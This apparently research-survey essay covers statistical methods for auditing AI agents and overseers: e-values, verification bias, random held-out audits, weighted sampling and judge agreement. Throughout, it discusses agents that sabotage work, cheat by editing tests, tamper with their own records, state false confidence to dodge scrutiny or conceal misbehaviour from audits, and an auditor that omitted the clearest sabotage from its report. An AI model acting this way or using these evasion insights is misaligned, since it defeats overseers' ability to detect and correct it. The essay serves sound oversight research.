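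*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that multiplying likelihood ratios in this way is equivalent to Abraham Wald's sequential test without its lower limit for accepting the hypothesis. Ville's inequality is more general than the limit Savage used for draws from an urn, because it also holds when the overseer decides what to examine next based on earlier results.

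*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses this freedom to search for a system's weak spots. The hypothesis is that the system meets a minimum standard in every group of cases that makes up at least, say, 5% of its work. At each step, the auditor picks a group and draws a random case from it. If the hypothesis is true, the bet is never favourable in any group, so the auditor can switch groups on a hunch without further correction.

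The researchers tried this on an AI system that extracts information about patients' housing, substance use and other circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but from 58% to 100% of the time across 28 categories. The researchers set the minimum standard at 83%. Their auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without seeing the category labels. Its best version detected the problem with fewer cases than auditors that followed a fixed plan, except for one that was given the weak categories in advance. In separate simulations, an auditor that was given the weak spot in advance could finish after 15 to 25 cases.

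A long exploratory phase can use up the overseer's money before it finds anything. In the coding example, thirty honest reports would reduce the overseer's 1 unit to about 0.006, which would then have to grow almost 3,500-fold to reach 20. Zhou and colleagues address this by dividing the initial stake among bets that start at different times, so some money is still available when the auditor finds a weak spot. The auditor can also revise the failure rate it bets on, provided it does so before seeing the next case.

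Zhou and colleagues prove, however, that no valid test of this kind can reliably pass a system before the auditor has used up a search budget fixed in advance, because the auditor might still be about to find a fault. Even then, a pass means only that this auditor's strategy found no fault. In their simulations, weaker auditors often passed faulty systems.

### What can make the bet unfair

The guarantee depends on each bet being fair if the hypothesis is true. If the overseer uses a search tool that brings up likely misstatements, it will find them more than 5% of the time even when the agent is within the limit. The overseer has to choose a group first and then draw from it at random.

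The judge's mistakes can also make the bet unfair. If the agent misstates 5% of failed tests, and the judge catches all of these but also flags 5% of honest reports, it will flag 9.75% of reports in total. The average multiplier rises from 1 to 1.15, and after 30 reports the overseer's average winnings will be about 66 times the starting stake. The developer can fix this by measuring the judge's false-positive rate and betting against a flag rate of 9.75% instead of 5%.

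Counting related cases separately can overstate the evidence. If one faulty tool causes ten misstatements in the same run, counting each one would multiply the overseer's money by more than a million. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well AI models read price charts, avoids this by combining all the results from an episode into one score before multiplying. A developer could similarly place one bet per run, or one per task if runs of the same task tend to go wrong together.

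An overseer's stated confidence is not an e-value, though it can look like one. If an overseer starts from even odds and becomes 95% confident of guilt, which is odds of 19 to 1, it seems to have found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19. But an e-value must average at most 1 over innocent targets, so a valid method could give a value of 19 to no more than one innocent target in 19. Nothing in a language model enforces this limit. If the overseer is 95% confident of guilt for a quarter of innocent targets, the average is at least 4.75, and a developer who acts on that confidence will accuse a quarter of them. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) warns that some measures of how compactly a model can encode data can also resemble e-values without being valid ones.

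The developer can use clean controls to turn stated odds into a valid e-value by dividing the suspect's odds by the average odds for the suspect and all the controls together. If the suspect's odds are 19 and the odds for 19 controls average 1, the overall average is 38/20, or 1.9, and the e-value is 19/1.9, or 10. The e-value is valid because the same calculation for all 20 targets always gives values that average 1, and an innocent suspect is equally likely to have any of them.

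Without controls, the overseer should only choose the cases and the bets. A judge can answer a yes-or-no question about each case, and an ordinary program can do the multiplication. The program will also keep track of the honest reports, which an overseer might forget.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise

A test based on e-values can show that a rate is too high without giving a good estimate of it. If the overseer stops after three misstatements in nine reports, the developer can conclude that the rate is above 5%, but not that it is 33%, because the overseer stopped just after a bad run.

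Pilditch's Bayesian stopping tool is designed for estimation. In its main tests, it stopped once the range that contained the true score with 97% probability was less than 5 percentage points wide. Across the nine settings, the score at that point differed from the full-run score by an average of 0.6 percentage points. The tool does not guarantee a limit on how often a developer will wrongly accuse a target, so it does not replace e-values for reaching a verdict.

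A range of 5 percentage points is also too wide for rare misconduct. When the measured rate falls below 1%, the tool multiplies the width by five before checking whether it can stop, so the actual range has to be less than 1 point wide. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, because the lowest score was about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately. Even a range of 1 point could leave a developer unsure whether an agent sabotages one run in 1,000 or nine in 1,000.

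## Random audits of what the overseer did not read

Adjusting a claim to account for the search that produced it cannot reveal misconduct the overseer never noticed. To find out how much the overseer missed, somebody has to read material it did not choose. A *held-out audit* checks a random sample of that material. Wijk and colleagues did something similar when they traced random messages to test their set of transcripts.

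### Checking only the flagged cases

Suppose an AI overseer examines 100,000 transcripts for sabotage and flags 500. People read all 500 and confirm 400. Those 400 are the only known cases, so the overseer's recall appears to be 100%. It would still appear to be 100% if 4,000 of the unflagged transcripts also contained sabotage.

Medical researchers call this *partial verification bias*. Doctors often order a definitive test, such as a biopsy, only when a cheaper test looks abnormal, so they rarely learn about the patients whom the cheaper test wrongly cleared. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking only positive results makes a test look better at finding disease, and worse at clearing healthy patients, than it is. Likewise, the only innocent transcripts people have read are the 100 that the overseer wrongly flagged, so its false-positive rate among the checked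 transcripts is 100%, although the true rate is about 0.1%.

Researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had the bias but their authors had not recognised it. Another review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It requires checking at least some of the cases that the test cleared, and then scaling up the results in each group:

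recall = (flagged × share confirmed) / (flagged × share confirmed + unflagged × share found to be misses)

Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an invented example with 500 patients in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of the 100 patients with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those 75 have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those 40 have cancer. Among patients with biopsies, the scan's recall is 50 out of 55, or 91%. But if the cancer rate in each group is the same for patients without biopsies, there should be about 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 with normal scans. The corrected recall is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

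To apply this to the overseer, the developer draws 1,000 of the 99,500 unflagged transcripts at random, and people find sabotage in two. That implies about 199 missed cases among all 99,500, and a recall of 400 / 599, or about 67%. Because this estimate is based on only two cases, the 95% confidence interval for the number of missed cases is wide, from about 24 to 717, so recall could be anywhere from 36% to 94%. If people instead read 10,000 transcripts and found 20 cases, the estimate would be the same, but the range for recall would narrow to about 57% to 77%.

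Cronin and Vickers show how much a few cases can change estimated recall. If two of the 40 biopsies, rather than five, had found cancer, the corrected recall would have been 77%. It would have been 87% with one and 100% with none. They also simulated a screening programme with 5,000 people, 10% of whom had a definitive test. Its estimates of how well the screening test separated sick people from healthy ones were about as imprecise as those from 100 fully checked patients. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. They calculated these intervals by resampling the observed cases, which cannot produce a missed case if the original sample has none.

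### No cases in the sample

If people read the 1,000 unflagged transcripts and find no sabotage, the overseer may have missed hundreds of cases. When a share *p* of the transcripts contain sabotage, the chance of finding none in *n* random ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, an upper limit with 95% confidence known as the *rule of three*. For 1,000 transcripts the limit is 0.3%, or about 300 missed cases among 99,500, which would put the overseer's recall at only 57%. If the readers recognise only 80% of cases, the limit rises to about 370.

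To rule out ten or more missed cases, people would have to read about 26,000 of the unflagged transcripts and find no missed cases among them.

### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers use the same kind of check in lawsuits. Each side may have to search millions of emails and hand over the relevant ones, so many lawyers let software learn from their decisions on some documents and then find the other relevant ones. In an *elusion test*, lawyers review a random sample of the documents that the software discarded. The *elusion rate* is the share of the sample that is relevant.

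A low elusion rate can be misleading. In the sabotage example, the overseer missed a third of the cases even though the rate is 2 in 1,000, or 0.2%. Sabotage is so rare in this record that an overseer that flagged nothing would have an elusion rate of only 0.6%. A developer therefore needs to convert the rate into a number of missed cases and compare that with the number found.

The people who read the sample should apply the same standard as those who checked the flags. In *differential verification*, researchers check positive and negative results in different ways. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, by de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, describes a study of a quick test for elbow fractures. Patients who failed the test had an X-ray, while most who passed only got a phone call a week or so later. When de Groot and colleagues recalculated the results using only X-rays,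 the test's reliability at ruling out fractures was lower than the study had reported and below the desired 97%.

A developer would make this mistake by having people study the flagged transcripts closely while an AI model skims the unflagged ones. If the skim catches half of the sabotage, the two cases it finds imply about 400 missed cases, and recall is 50% instead of 67%. Even one false alarm would matter when there are only two real cases, so a person should confirm each case the model finds.

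Hiding where each document came from is one way to keep the standard constant. In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a US price-fixing case, a 2018 court order called for a final check on a mix of documents: 500 that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that the software had excluded. The expert who read them was not to know which group each document came from.

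The sample also has to be random. Begg and Greenes's correction relies on the missing-at-random assumption, which here means that the choice of which cleared transcripts to check does not depend on whether they contain sabotage. If a reviewer checks the cleared transcripts with the oddest file names, the sample may contain far more or far less sabotage than the rest. A developer can make the assumption true by drawing the sample with a random number generator.

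### Rare behaviour

If one transcript in 10,000 contains sabotage, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including a case. A search that makes each pick a hundred times more likely to contain sabotage would find about ten cases in 1,000 picks, and would almost always find at least one. A developer who spends the whole budget on random reading will probably miss sabotage this rare, which matters when a single act could do serious harm.

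This is a good argument for directed search, but it gives no estimate of what the search missed, including any kind of sabotage nobody thought to look for.

The developer can use the directed search to find cases and the random sample to estimate how many remain. In the example of the 100,000 transcripts, the 400 confirmed cases add 400 to the total however the overseer found them, because people have checked every flag. The random sample only has to represent the transcripts that nobody has checked. An overseer's findings can therefore count toward the total even if it followed its hunches for days without recording why it opened each file.

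### A known chance for every transcript

A more flexible design gives every transcript a known chance of being read, with a higher chance for the suspicious ones. Suppose the overseer sorts the 1,000 coding runs into 100 that look suspicious and 900 that do not. A program then makes a random draw for each run, so that a suspicious one has a 50% chance of being read and any other has a 10% chance. The developer records these chances and weights each case found by the inverse of its chance:

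estimated number of cases = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

This method, called *inverse-probability weighting*, sums over the runs that somebody read. Here yᵢ is 1 if run *i* contains cheating and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability that run *i* would be read.

| Group | Runs | Chance of being read | Runs read | Cases found | Weight of each case | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 100 | 50% | 50 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
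| Other | 900 | 10% | 90 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 140 | 21 | | 50 |

The estimated prevalence is 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Without the weights, the developer would have reported 21 in 140, or 15%.

The weights work because a guilty run with a 10% chance of being read adds 10 to the total one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so it adds 1 on average, as does a guilty run with any other chance above zero. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the overseer's suspicions are worthless, although good suspicions make it more precise. In this example, the estimated number of cases would have a standard deviation of about 11 from one draw to the next. Reading 140 runs at random would give a standard deviation of about 17 and find only about seven cases.

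If the 900 unsuspicious runs had no chance of being read, their ten cases would never enter the estimate. A tiny chance is nearly as bad, because at 0.1% a single case found among them would count as 1,000 cases, more than the number of runs in the group. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, therefore set a minimum chance of review for every item, and compare this minimum to the routine checks service teams make on even their easiest cases.

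Their method also lets the chance of reading each run change as evidence comes in, which suits a self-directed overseer. After finding cheating in several runs with edited tests, the overseer could raise the chance for similar runs to 80%. But the overseer has to set each chance before anyone reads the run, and a program has to make the draw. If the overseer reports a 10% chance for a run it opened on a hunch, that run's weight will be wrong.

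Ao and colleagues prove that reading more cases does not remove the error from an unweighted average. As the number of audits grows, the average settles on

(average of πᵢ × yᵢ) / (average of πᵢ)

For the coding runs this is 0.021 / 0.14, or 15%, however many runs of the same kind the developer adds.

### Choosing the chances well

*Active testing* sets each item's chance of being selected so that a few labels give a precise estimate. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues used it in *Active Testing* (2021) to measure how often machine-learning models make mistakes. A second model predicts how badly the tested model will do on each unlabelled item, and items with larger predicted errors are more likely to be labelled. The second model can update its predictions after each label. Weights then correct the estimate for the items' unequal chances of selection.

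If the predictions were perfect, a single label would be enough. Let Lᵢ be the error on item *i*, and suppose the chance of drawing each item is its share of the total error, Lᵢ / ΣL. Dividing the error on the drawn item by its chance gives

Lᵢ / (Lᵢ / ΣL) = ΣL

which is the total error, whichever item comes up. Real predictions are never that good, and the danger lies in an item that looks safe but is not. It rarely gets a label, and when it does, its weight is enormous. An overseer that is sure it knows what sabotage looks like would create the same problem, which a minimum chance for every transcript limits.

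Tax authorities face a similar choice between auditing people who have probably underpaid and estimating how much is underpaid overall. The US Internal Revenue Service has traditionally used separate random audits to estimate the *tax gap*, the difference between what everyone owes and what they pay. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the agency to see whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. Their method predicts how much each return understates the tax owed, groups returns with similar predictions, and audits more heavily in the groups where it expects to recover more money. Every return keeps some chance of an audit, so the weighted results still give an unbiased estimate of the gap. On real tax data, the method recovered about as much money as methods that did not guarantee an unbiased estimate.

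Random audits also show a tax authority where its predictions are wrong. If it audited only the returns its model flagged and then trained the next model on the results, the new model would learn nothing about the kinds of evasion the old one missed. If a developer used an overseer's confirmed findings to train or instruct its successor, the successor would have the same blind spot.

### Adding the AI judge's scores

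An AI judge can often give a score to every transcript, even when people can read only a few hundred. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses all of the scores and then corrects them with the human verdicts. In the version that Ao and colleagues use, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ [Fᵢ + (Aᵢ / πᵢ) × (Yᵢ − Fᵢ)]

where *N* is the number of transcripts, Fᵢ is the judge's score for transcript *i*, Yᵢ is the human verdict, and Aᵢ is 1 if a person read the transcript and 0 if not. The first term averages the judge's scores. The second estimates how far they are off.

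Suppose a judge flags 5.2% of 100,000 transcripts, and people read a random 500. In that sample, the judge wrongly flagged three transcripts and missed two it should have flagged, so it flagged one too many, or 0.2% of the sample. Subtracting that gives a corrected estimate of 5.0%, with a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. An estimate from the 500 human verdicts alone would have a margin of 1.9 points, and it would take about 2,300 verdicts to match the precision of the corrected estimate.

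The gain in precision depends on the judge making fewer mistakes than there are guilty transcripts. If the judge had wrongly flagged 20 of the 500 transcripts and missed five guilty ones, its 25 mistakes would have equalled the number of guilty transcripts in the sample, and the combined estimate would have been no more precise than the human verdicts alone. For a behaviour that occurs in 1% of transcripts, a judge with a 5% false-positive rate would make the estimate less precise. Ao and colleagues also describe a version that uses earlier audits to set the judge's weight, which should limit this loss of precision.

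The human verdicts are essential when comparing targets. A judge may favour long answers, for instance, and so overrate whichever target writes more. Ao and colleagues prove that no number of judge scores alone can guarantee the right choice between targets, because two situations with different best targets can produce identical scores.

But comparing AI set-ups may take few human verdicts. Ao and colleagues tested four set-ups, two AI models with two prompts each, on sorting 385 queries from bank customers by what the customer wanted. They wanted to find a set-up whose accuracy was within one percentage point of the best. When they drew queries at random and revealed the correct answers, they needed 222 answers on average. All four set-ups agreed on 338 of the queries, so the researchers also tried drawing only from the other 47, which took 28 answers. Adapting the draw to earlier results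 reduced this to 24.

Skipping the 338 queries was safe for comparing the four set-ups, because a query that they all answer the same way cannot make one more accurate than another. It would not be safe for measuring how accurate each set-up is, because all four may give the same wrong answer. Similarly, a developer who wants to know whether target A sabotages more work than target B can concentrate on the tasks where they behaved differently, but must also read the other tasks to find out how much work each one sabotages.

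The guarantees can also require a lot of data. Ao and colleagues have a method for cases where each human verdict applies to only one answer. In a trial with four set-ups, its error margins always contained the truth, but it had not reached a decision after 2,000 rounds in any of 1,000 simulated runs.

### Letting confidence direct the audits

It seems sensible to have people check the decisions an AI system is least sure about. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies this for a stream of AI decisions in which the share of wrong decisions must stay below a set limit. The simplest way to guarantee a limit of 5% is to have people check a random 95% of decisions, because then no more than about 5% can be wrong, even if every unchecked decision is. Checking fewer while keeping the guarantee requires knowing which decisions are likely to be right.

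A model's confidence can help estimate its accuracy even when that confidence is inaccurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) grouped GPT-5.5's answers to a standard set of test questions by the model's confidence, checked a random sample from each group, and weighted each group's result by its size. The resulting estimates of the model's accuracy, which was 80.5%, had almost no bias. With 200 checks, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points when the checks were divided in proportion to group size and 4.6 points when they were divided equally. A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so grouping by confidence helped only slightly, and dividing the checks equally was much worse than not grouping at all.

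Checking the cases where an agent is least confident can catch less misconduct than checking cases at random. Suppose 50 of 1,000 coding runs contain cheating, and the agent is confident in those runs because the tests passed, but unsure about honest work on hard problems. The 100 least confident runs might then include only two with cheating, while a random 100 would include about five. Xuan and colleagues found that a small model grew more confident in its wrong answers after searching the web, which suggests one way this could happen. An agent that wants to avoid scrutiny could also state high confidence.

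Another model's confidence may be a better guide. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) used a second model's probabilities in place of the agent's own confidence, and audits guided by them did better than random ones. The signal was less useful when the agent reviewed its own work. On database queries, reviews triggered by the signal scored 0.499, compared with 0.510 for reviews without it and 0.515 for reviews with a scrambled version.

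### Certifying that nobody needs to read the rest

Some developers may want a guarantee that they can leave part of the reading to an AI judge. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) ask what share of agent runs a judge can mark as successes or failures on its own while keeping its error rate on those runs within a limit. They use runs with known outcomes to find a score beyond which the judge is reliable enough, and they aim for 95% confidence in the result.

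The usual calculation treats every run as independent, although attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. One set of 520 terminal sessions covered only 13 tasks and held about as much information as 30 independent sessions. On a set of web tasks whose results were even more closely related, the usual method let the judge decide 98% of runs with an error limit of 20%. When Gan and colleagues redrew the tasks at random, the judge's error rate exceeded that limit in 17.5% of the redraws, instead of the intended 5%.

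Two standard bounds that allow for related runs had the opposite problem and certified nothing on any of the seven sets of runs that Gan and colleagues tried. One uses a single run from each task, and the other treats each task's average as one observation. The arithmetic behind the rule of three helps to explain this result. A developer needs 29 independent cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 10%. Gan and colleagues consider 40 possible cut-off scores, and a Bonferroni correction for these raises the number to 64. A single error raises it to 86, and five of the seven sets had fewer than 70 tasks. The largest set had 382 tasks, but the judge could not tell from the transcripts whether the agents had succeeded, because hidden tests decided that.

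Gan and colleagues' alternative repeatedly draws a new set of tasks from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the judge's error rate each time. It accepts a cut-off only if nearly all of these rates stay within the limit. With the researchers' best judges, this certified 30% to 84% of runs wherever a judge was usable. The method is approximate and has no guarantee for small numbers of tasks, but in simulations with as few as 20 tasks it exceeded its limit in at most 1% of trials. The usual method also passed three simulations designed to make it fail, so the evidence against it comes from the real web tasks.

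A stronger model is not necessarily a certifiable judge. Four of the six frontier set-ups that Gan and colleagues tested could not be certified to make any decisions. The best one could make more than 70% of the decisions on one set of web tasks, but none on a set of customer-service tasks requiring tools.

A limit on the overall error rate offers little protection against rare misconduct. If 1% of transcripts contain sabotage, a judge that clears every transcript without reading it is wrong only 1% of the time, well within a 10% limit. The developer needs a limit on the share of sabotage the judge misses, and has to estimate that share from a random sample of the transcripts the judge cleared.

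### Agents that anticipate the audit

A target that knows what the overseer looks for can misbehave in other ways. For example, if the overseer opens only runs with edited tests, the target can copy its answers from the internet instead. With random audits, the overseer might open any run, so the target risks being caught whenever it misbehaves.

Random audits may need only a small share of the checking budget. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) considers a model that reports which factors influenced its answer, and a verifier that can check only some of them. If the verifier concentrates on the factors the model calls important, the model can reduce scrutiny by leaving factors out of its report. Setting aside 10% of the checks for factors chosen regardless of the report was enough to make honest reporting a better strategy for the model than reporting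 nothing in almost every case tested.

Those checks could still reveal whether a factor had mattered, but an agent that controls its own logs may be able to erase the evidence. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) use an economic model to show that more auditing deters some misconduct but leads agents that still misbehave to hide it better. In their model, rare random audits therefore work only if evidence survives concealment, penalties are large enough, and agents can't learn in advance which runs will be audited.

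## Taking the choice of evidence away from the judge

A developer who distrusts a self-directed overseer's verdict can give the overseer's evidence to a fresh judge. Suppose the overseer has searched 1,000 coding runs, decided that the agent tampers with tests, and quoted 12 suspicious edits. The fresh judge hasn't already reached a conclusion, so it may notice that five of the edits repaired broken tests. But it sees only the edits the overseer picked, not the hundreds of runs in which the agent left the tests alone.

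The fresh judge doesn't have the overseer's *commitment*, the tendency to interpret evidence in favour of a theory one already holds, but selection bias still affects its judgment. As in the earlier example of the suspicious excerpt, a judge with no information about the search will overestimate the chance of guilt, even if it starts with no favoured theory.

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced both kinds of failure in a fact-checking system. A search program collects up to eight passages about a claim, and a separate model judges the claim from them. When the program searched small collections of relevant passages, a single search gave the judge complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Most of the remaining errors therefore arose after the search. With the full collections, which included about 20 million Wikipedia passages,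 accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, and letting a model plan follow-up searches did not restore it.

### Reading everything or following a fixed list

A judge that reads every transcript can't skip any because of an early hunch, and if a fresh copy of the judge reads each one, a suspicion from one transcript can't bias the reading of later ones. The main drawback is cost. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, reading a thousand transcripts of a million tokens each costs $1,000, and a new question may require reading them all again.

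Even a judge that reads everything can miss misconduct. In the Hugging Face investigation, an early sweep for deception covered every transcript but missed the agents' tampering with their own records. Some misconduct is visible only when the judge compares distant passages. Suppose an agent promises not to touch a server, then changes it much later in the transcript. If the developer splits the transcript into 100 chunks and a fresh judge reads each, neither the chunk with the promise nor the chunk with the change looks wrong. Comparing every pair of chunks would take 4,950 comparisons and 99 times as much reading. A judge could instead carry notes from chunk to chunk, but then an early suspicion could influence how it reads the rest.

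The order of the evidence can matter even in a short text. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues gave a small model 300 claims, each with a set of passages, usually eight. The model judged each claim five times with the passages in different orders, and it reached the same verdict all five times on only 200 claims. A developer can have several copies of a model read the evidence in different orders and treat disagreement as a sign that the verdict is fragile.

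Selection bias can return at the last step, when someone combines the findings. In Anthropic's saboteur game, the automated auditor flagged sabotage in individual transcripts but left the clearest examples out of its overall report. An ordinary program can avoid this by counting the flags and listing every flagged transcript.

An option that takes less work is to list what the judge will read before the investigation starts, such as the test changes and final message in every run. The judge then can't choose evidence based on an early hunch, and it reads the same kinds of evidence for every target. But the list still reflects what its author expected to find. Suppose the agent cheated in 50 of the 1,000 runs, by editing tests in 30 and copying answers from the internet in 20. A judge that reads only the test changes could correctly report that the agent cheated by editing tests in 3% of runs,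 but it couldn't determine that the overall cheating rate was 5%.

### A judge that does not know the theory

Forensic scientists have a procedure, *linear sequential unmasking*, that keeps information about a suspect from influencing how they read the evidence. A fingerprint examiner studies the print from the crime scene and records its distinctive features before seeing the suspect's prints. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the procedure restricts how examiners can later change their first analysis and requires them to document any changes.

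The FBI mistakenly matched a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings investigation to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. The error showed the danger of working backwards from a suspect. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory adopted a more linear approach at least partly because an official inquiry found circular reasoning in the case.

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners judged prints they had judged before. After hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi, they changed 17% of their earlier judgements. They might have made some of those changes on any second reading, but a systematic review cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* also found signs of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14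 forensic disciplines.

When irrelevant information leads examiners to accept weaker matches, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes how Bill Thompson modelled this effect in reply to people who argue that more context makes examiners' decisions more accurate. An AI judge still needs relevant context, because it can't tell whether an agent cheated without knowing what the agent's instructions allowed.

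*Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version of the procedure that starts with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information. A developer could apply it to an AI judge in three steps:

1. The judge reads each excerpt in context and records what the agent did.
2. It receives the agent's instructions and decides whether they allowed the action.
3. It sees the overseer's theory and may revise its verdict, but must record the change and the reason.

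This method protects the judge from the overseer's commitment but does not remove the selection bias, because the overseer still chooses the excerpts. It is also hard to apply to the search itself. *Decision-making at the crime scene* notes that it is unclear how to use the method for examining crime scenes, where investigators have to decide what to look for. An AI overseer searching a large record faces the same difficulty.

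The choice of excerpts can also reveal the overseer's theory. A judge that receives 12 edited tests will guess it. Forensic laboratories can use *evidence line-ups*, which mix the suspect's material with material from other people. A developer could similarly mix the overseer's excerpts with excerpts from clean controls that also contain edited tests.

Even a judge that doesn't know the theory may draw a conclusion from irrelevant material. Pavlíček and colleagues tested this by replacing the relevant passages in each packet with passages about other claims. In one arrangement, two models proposed quotations for or against the claim, and an auditor assessed each quotation without knowing which side it was meant to support. The system still reached a verdict on 38 of the 300 claims. Most of these verdicts matched the known answers, perhaps because some passages were relevant or the models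 remembered the facts. But the auditor rejected the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals because an unrelated passage mentioned a prank website called React 365.

### Judges who have read the file

Courts face a similar problem when a judge reads the investigators' file before a trial. In experiments in the 1980s, the German legal scholar Bernd Schünemann had criminal judges decide the same case, some with the file and some without it. All 17 who had read the file convicted the defendant, compared with 8 of the 18 who had not. The file could have influenced the judges by committing them to an early theory and by adding evidence that investigators had selected, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

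The law nevertheless often allows one body to investigate and decide. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), a doctor objected that the medical board investigating him would also decide whether to suspend his licence. The US Supreme Court allowed this, partly because it presumed that officials were honest and able to judge fairly. It also noted that judges may issue an arrest warrant, which requires only enough evidence to proceed, and later preside over the trial, where the charge must be proved. In *Menarini v. Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a fine imposed by a competition authority that had investigated the case itself, because independent courts could fully review the decision.

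Developers have no comparable reason to presume that an untested AI overseer is fair. But they can treat its verdict as grounds for further investigation with a higher standard of proof. They can also arrange an independent review, provided the reviewer can examine the whole record and not only the overseer's file.

### A different model as the judge

The tool Bloom tests a target model for one named behaviour. A model writes scenarios, holds conversations with the target and scores the results. In *BLOOM-WILT*, Skapars and Manino (2026) checked whether the choice of scoring model matters. They tested whether a small Qwen model encourages self-harm, and swapped the roles of tester and scorer between Gemma 4 and the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6.

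| Model that wrote the scenarios and messages | Judge | Average score for the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Gemma 4 | 99.5% |
| Gemma 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemma 4 | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.6% |

The scores stayed high, but the more capable judge gave lower ones. The judges' agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.95 on conversations with Gemma's messages and 0.90 on those with Sonnet's. This is only weak evidence that the choice of judge doesn't matter, because the researchers tested one target for one behaviour and steered its answers so strongly that nearly every conversation showed that behaviour.

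Sonnet also rescored transcripts from other ways of running the test. When Gemma's scores had helped to choose the transcripts, the averages usually fell, in one case from 66.2% to 55.4% and in another from 64.7% to 44.9%. In two versions that had not used Gemma's scores to choose transcripts, the averages barely changed, going from 31.7% to 33.4% and from 33.5% to 33.4%. This is probably because choosing the highest scores also selects for Gemma's errors, which Sonnet does not fully share. The averages in those two versions were also lower to begin with, which left less room for a fall.

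A second judge adds less information when it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose 10% of runs contain cheating, and a judge flags 80% of those and 10% of clean runs. One flag raises the chance of cheating from 10% to 47%. A second flag from an equally accurate judge whose errors are independent of the first judge's raises it to 88%. If the second judge always repeats the first, the chance stays at 47%.

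Pavlíček and colleagues measured shared errors with

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, two judges agree on a claim if both are right or both are wrong, and their expected agreement is what their accuracies alone would produce. If two judges are each right 80% of the time, their expected agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 90% of claims, κ is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

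Using models from different companies did not make the errors more independent. Two Qwen judges of different sizes had a κ of 0.52, while the larger Qwen and a Gemma model had 0.78. The larger Qwen and Gemma were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Both often declined to decide, which probably explains much of the overlap. The larger Qwen was right on only 156 of the 300 claims, compared with 186 for the smaller one, because it so often declined to decide. A developer therefore has to test possible judges on similar cases with known answers, instead of relying on a model's size or maker.

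Some judges correct particular biases better than others. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) planted misleading cues in factual questions, such as a claim that most people had chosen a certain answer. An older Qwen model answered first, then a second model, the auditor, read its reasoning and gave the final answer. GPT-4o was the best auditor for three types of cue, but when the cue was a wrong opinion stated by the user, accuracy with GPT-4o as auditor was 64%, slightly below Qwen's 65.5% alone. With GLM-5 as auditor, accuracy for that type of cue was 89%.

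Choosing the auditor by type of cue gave an average accuracy of 88.4% on separate test questions, compared with 82.4% when GPT-4o audited everything and 80.5% without an audit. Nearly all the gain over GPT-4o came from using GLM-5 for user opinions. The researchers gave the selection program the type of cue in each question, but a developer usually won't know which bias has affected an overseer.

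A model that resists bias may still be a poor auditor. When the cue concerned majority opinion, Kimi-K2.5 was right 87.5% of the time on its own and Qwen 83%, but Kimi-K2.5 was right only 40% of the time after reading Qwen's reasoning. This is another reason to hide the first judge's reasoning until the second has answered.

### Searchers with opposed briefs

A developer could also give two overseers the same record and ask one to find evidence of cheating and the other to find innocent explanations. Each would still select evidence, but the judge would see selections from both sides.

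The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole made the classic case for having opposing advocates gather the evidence in *Advocates* (1999). Suppose an employer hires one investigator to look for evidence for and against a change, but can base the pay only on the final decision. If the investigator finds equally strong evidence on both sides, the employer keeps things as they are, just as if the investigator had found nothing. Paying for no change therefore rewards an investigator who doesn't search, while paying for a change discourages one who has found evidence on one side from looking for evidence on the other. Hiring a separate advocate for each side gives both advocates a reason to search.

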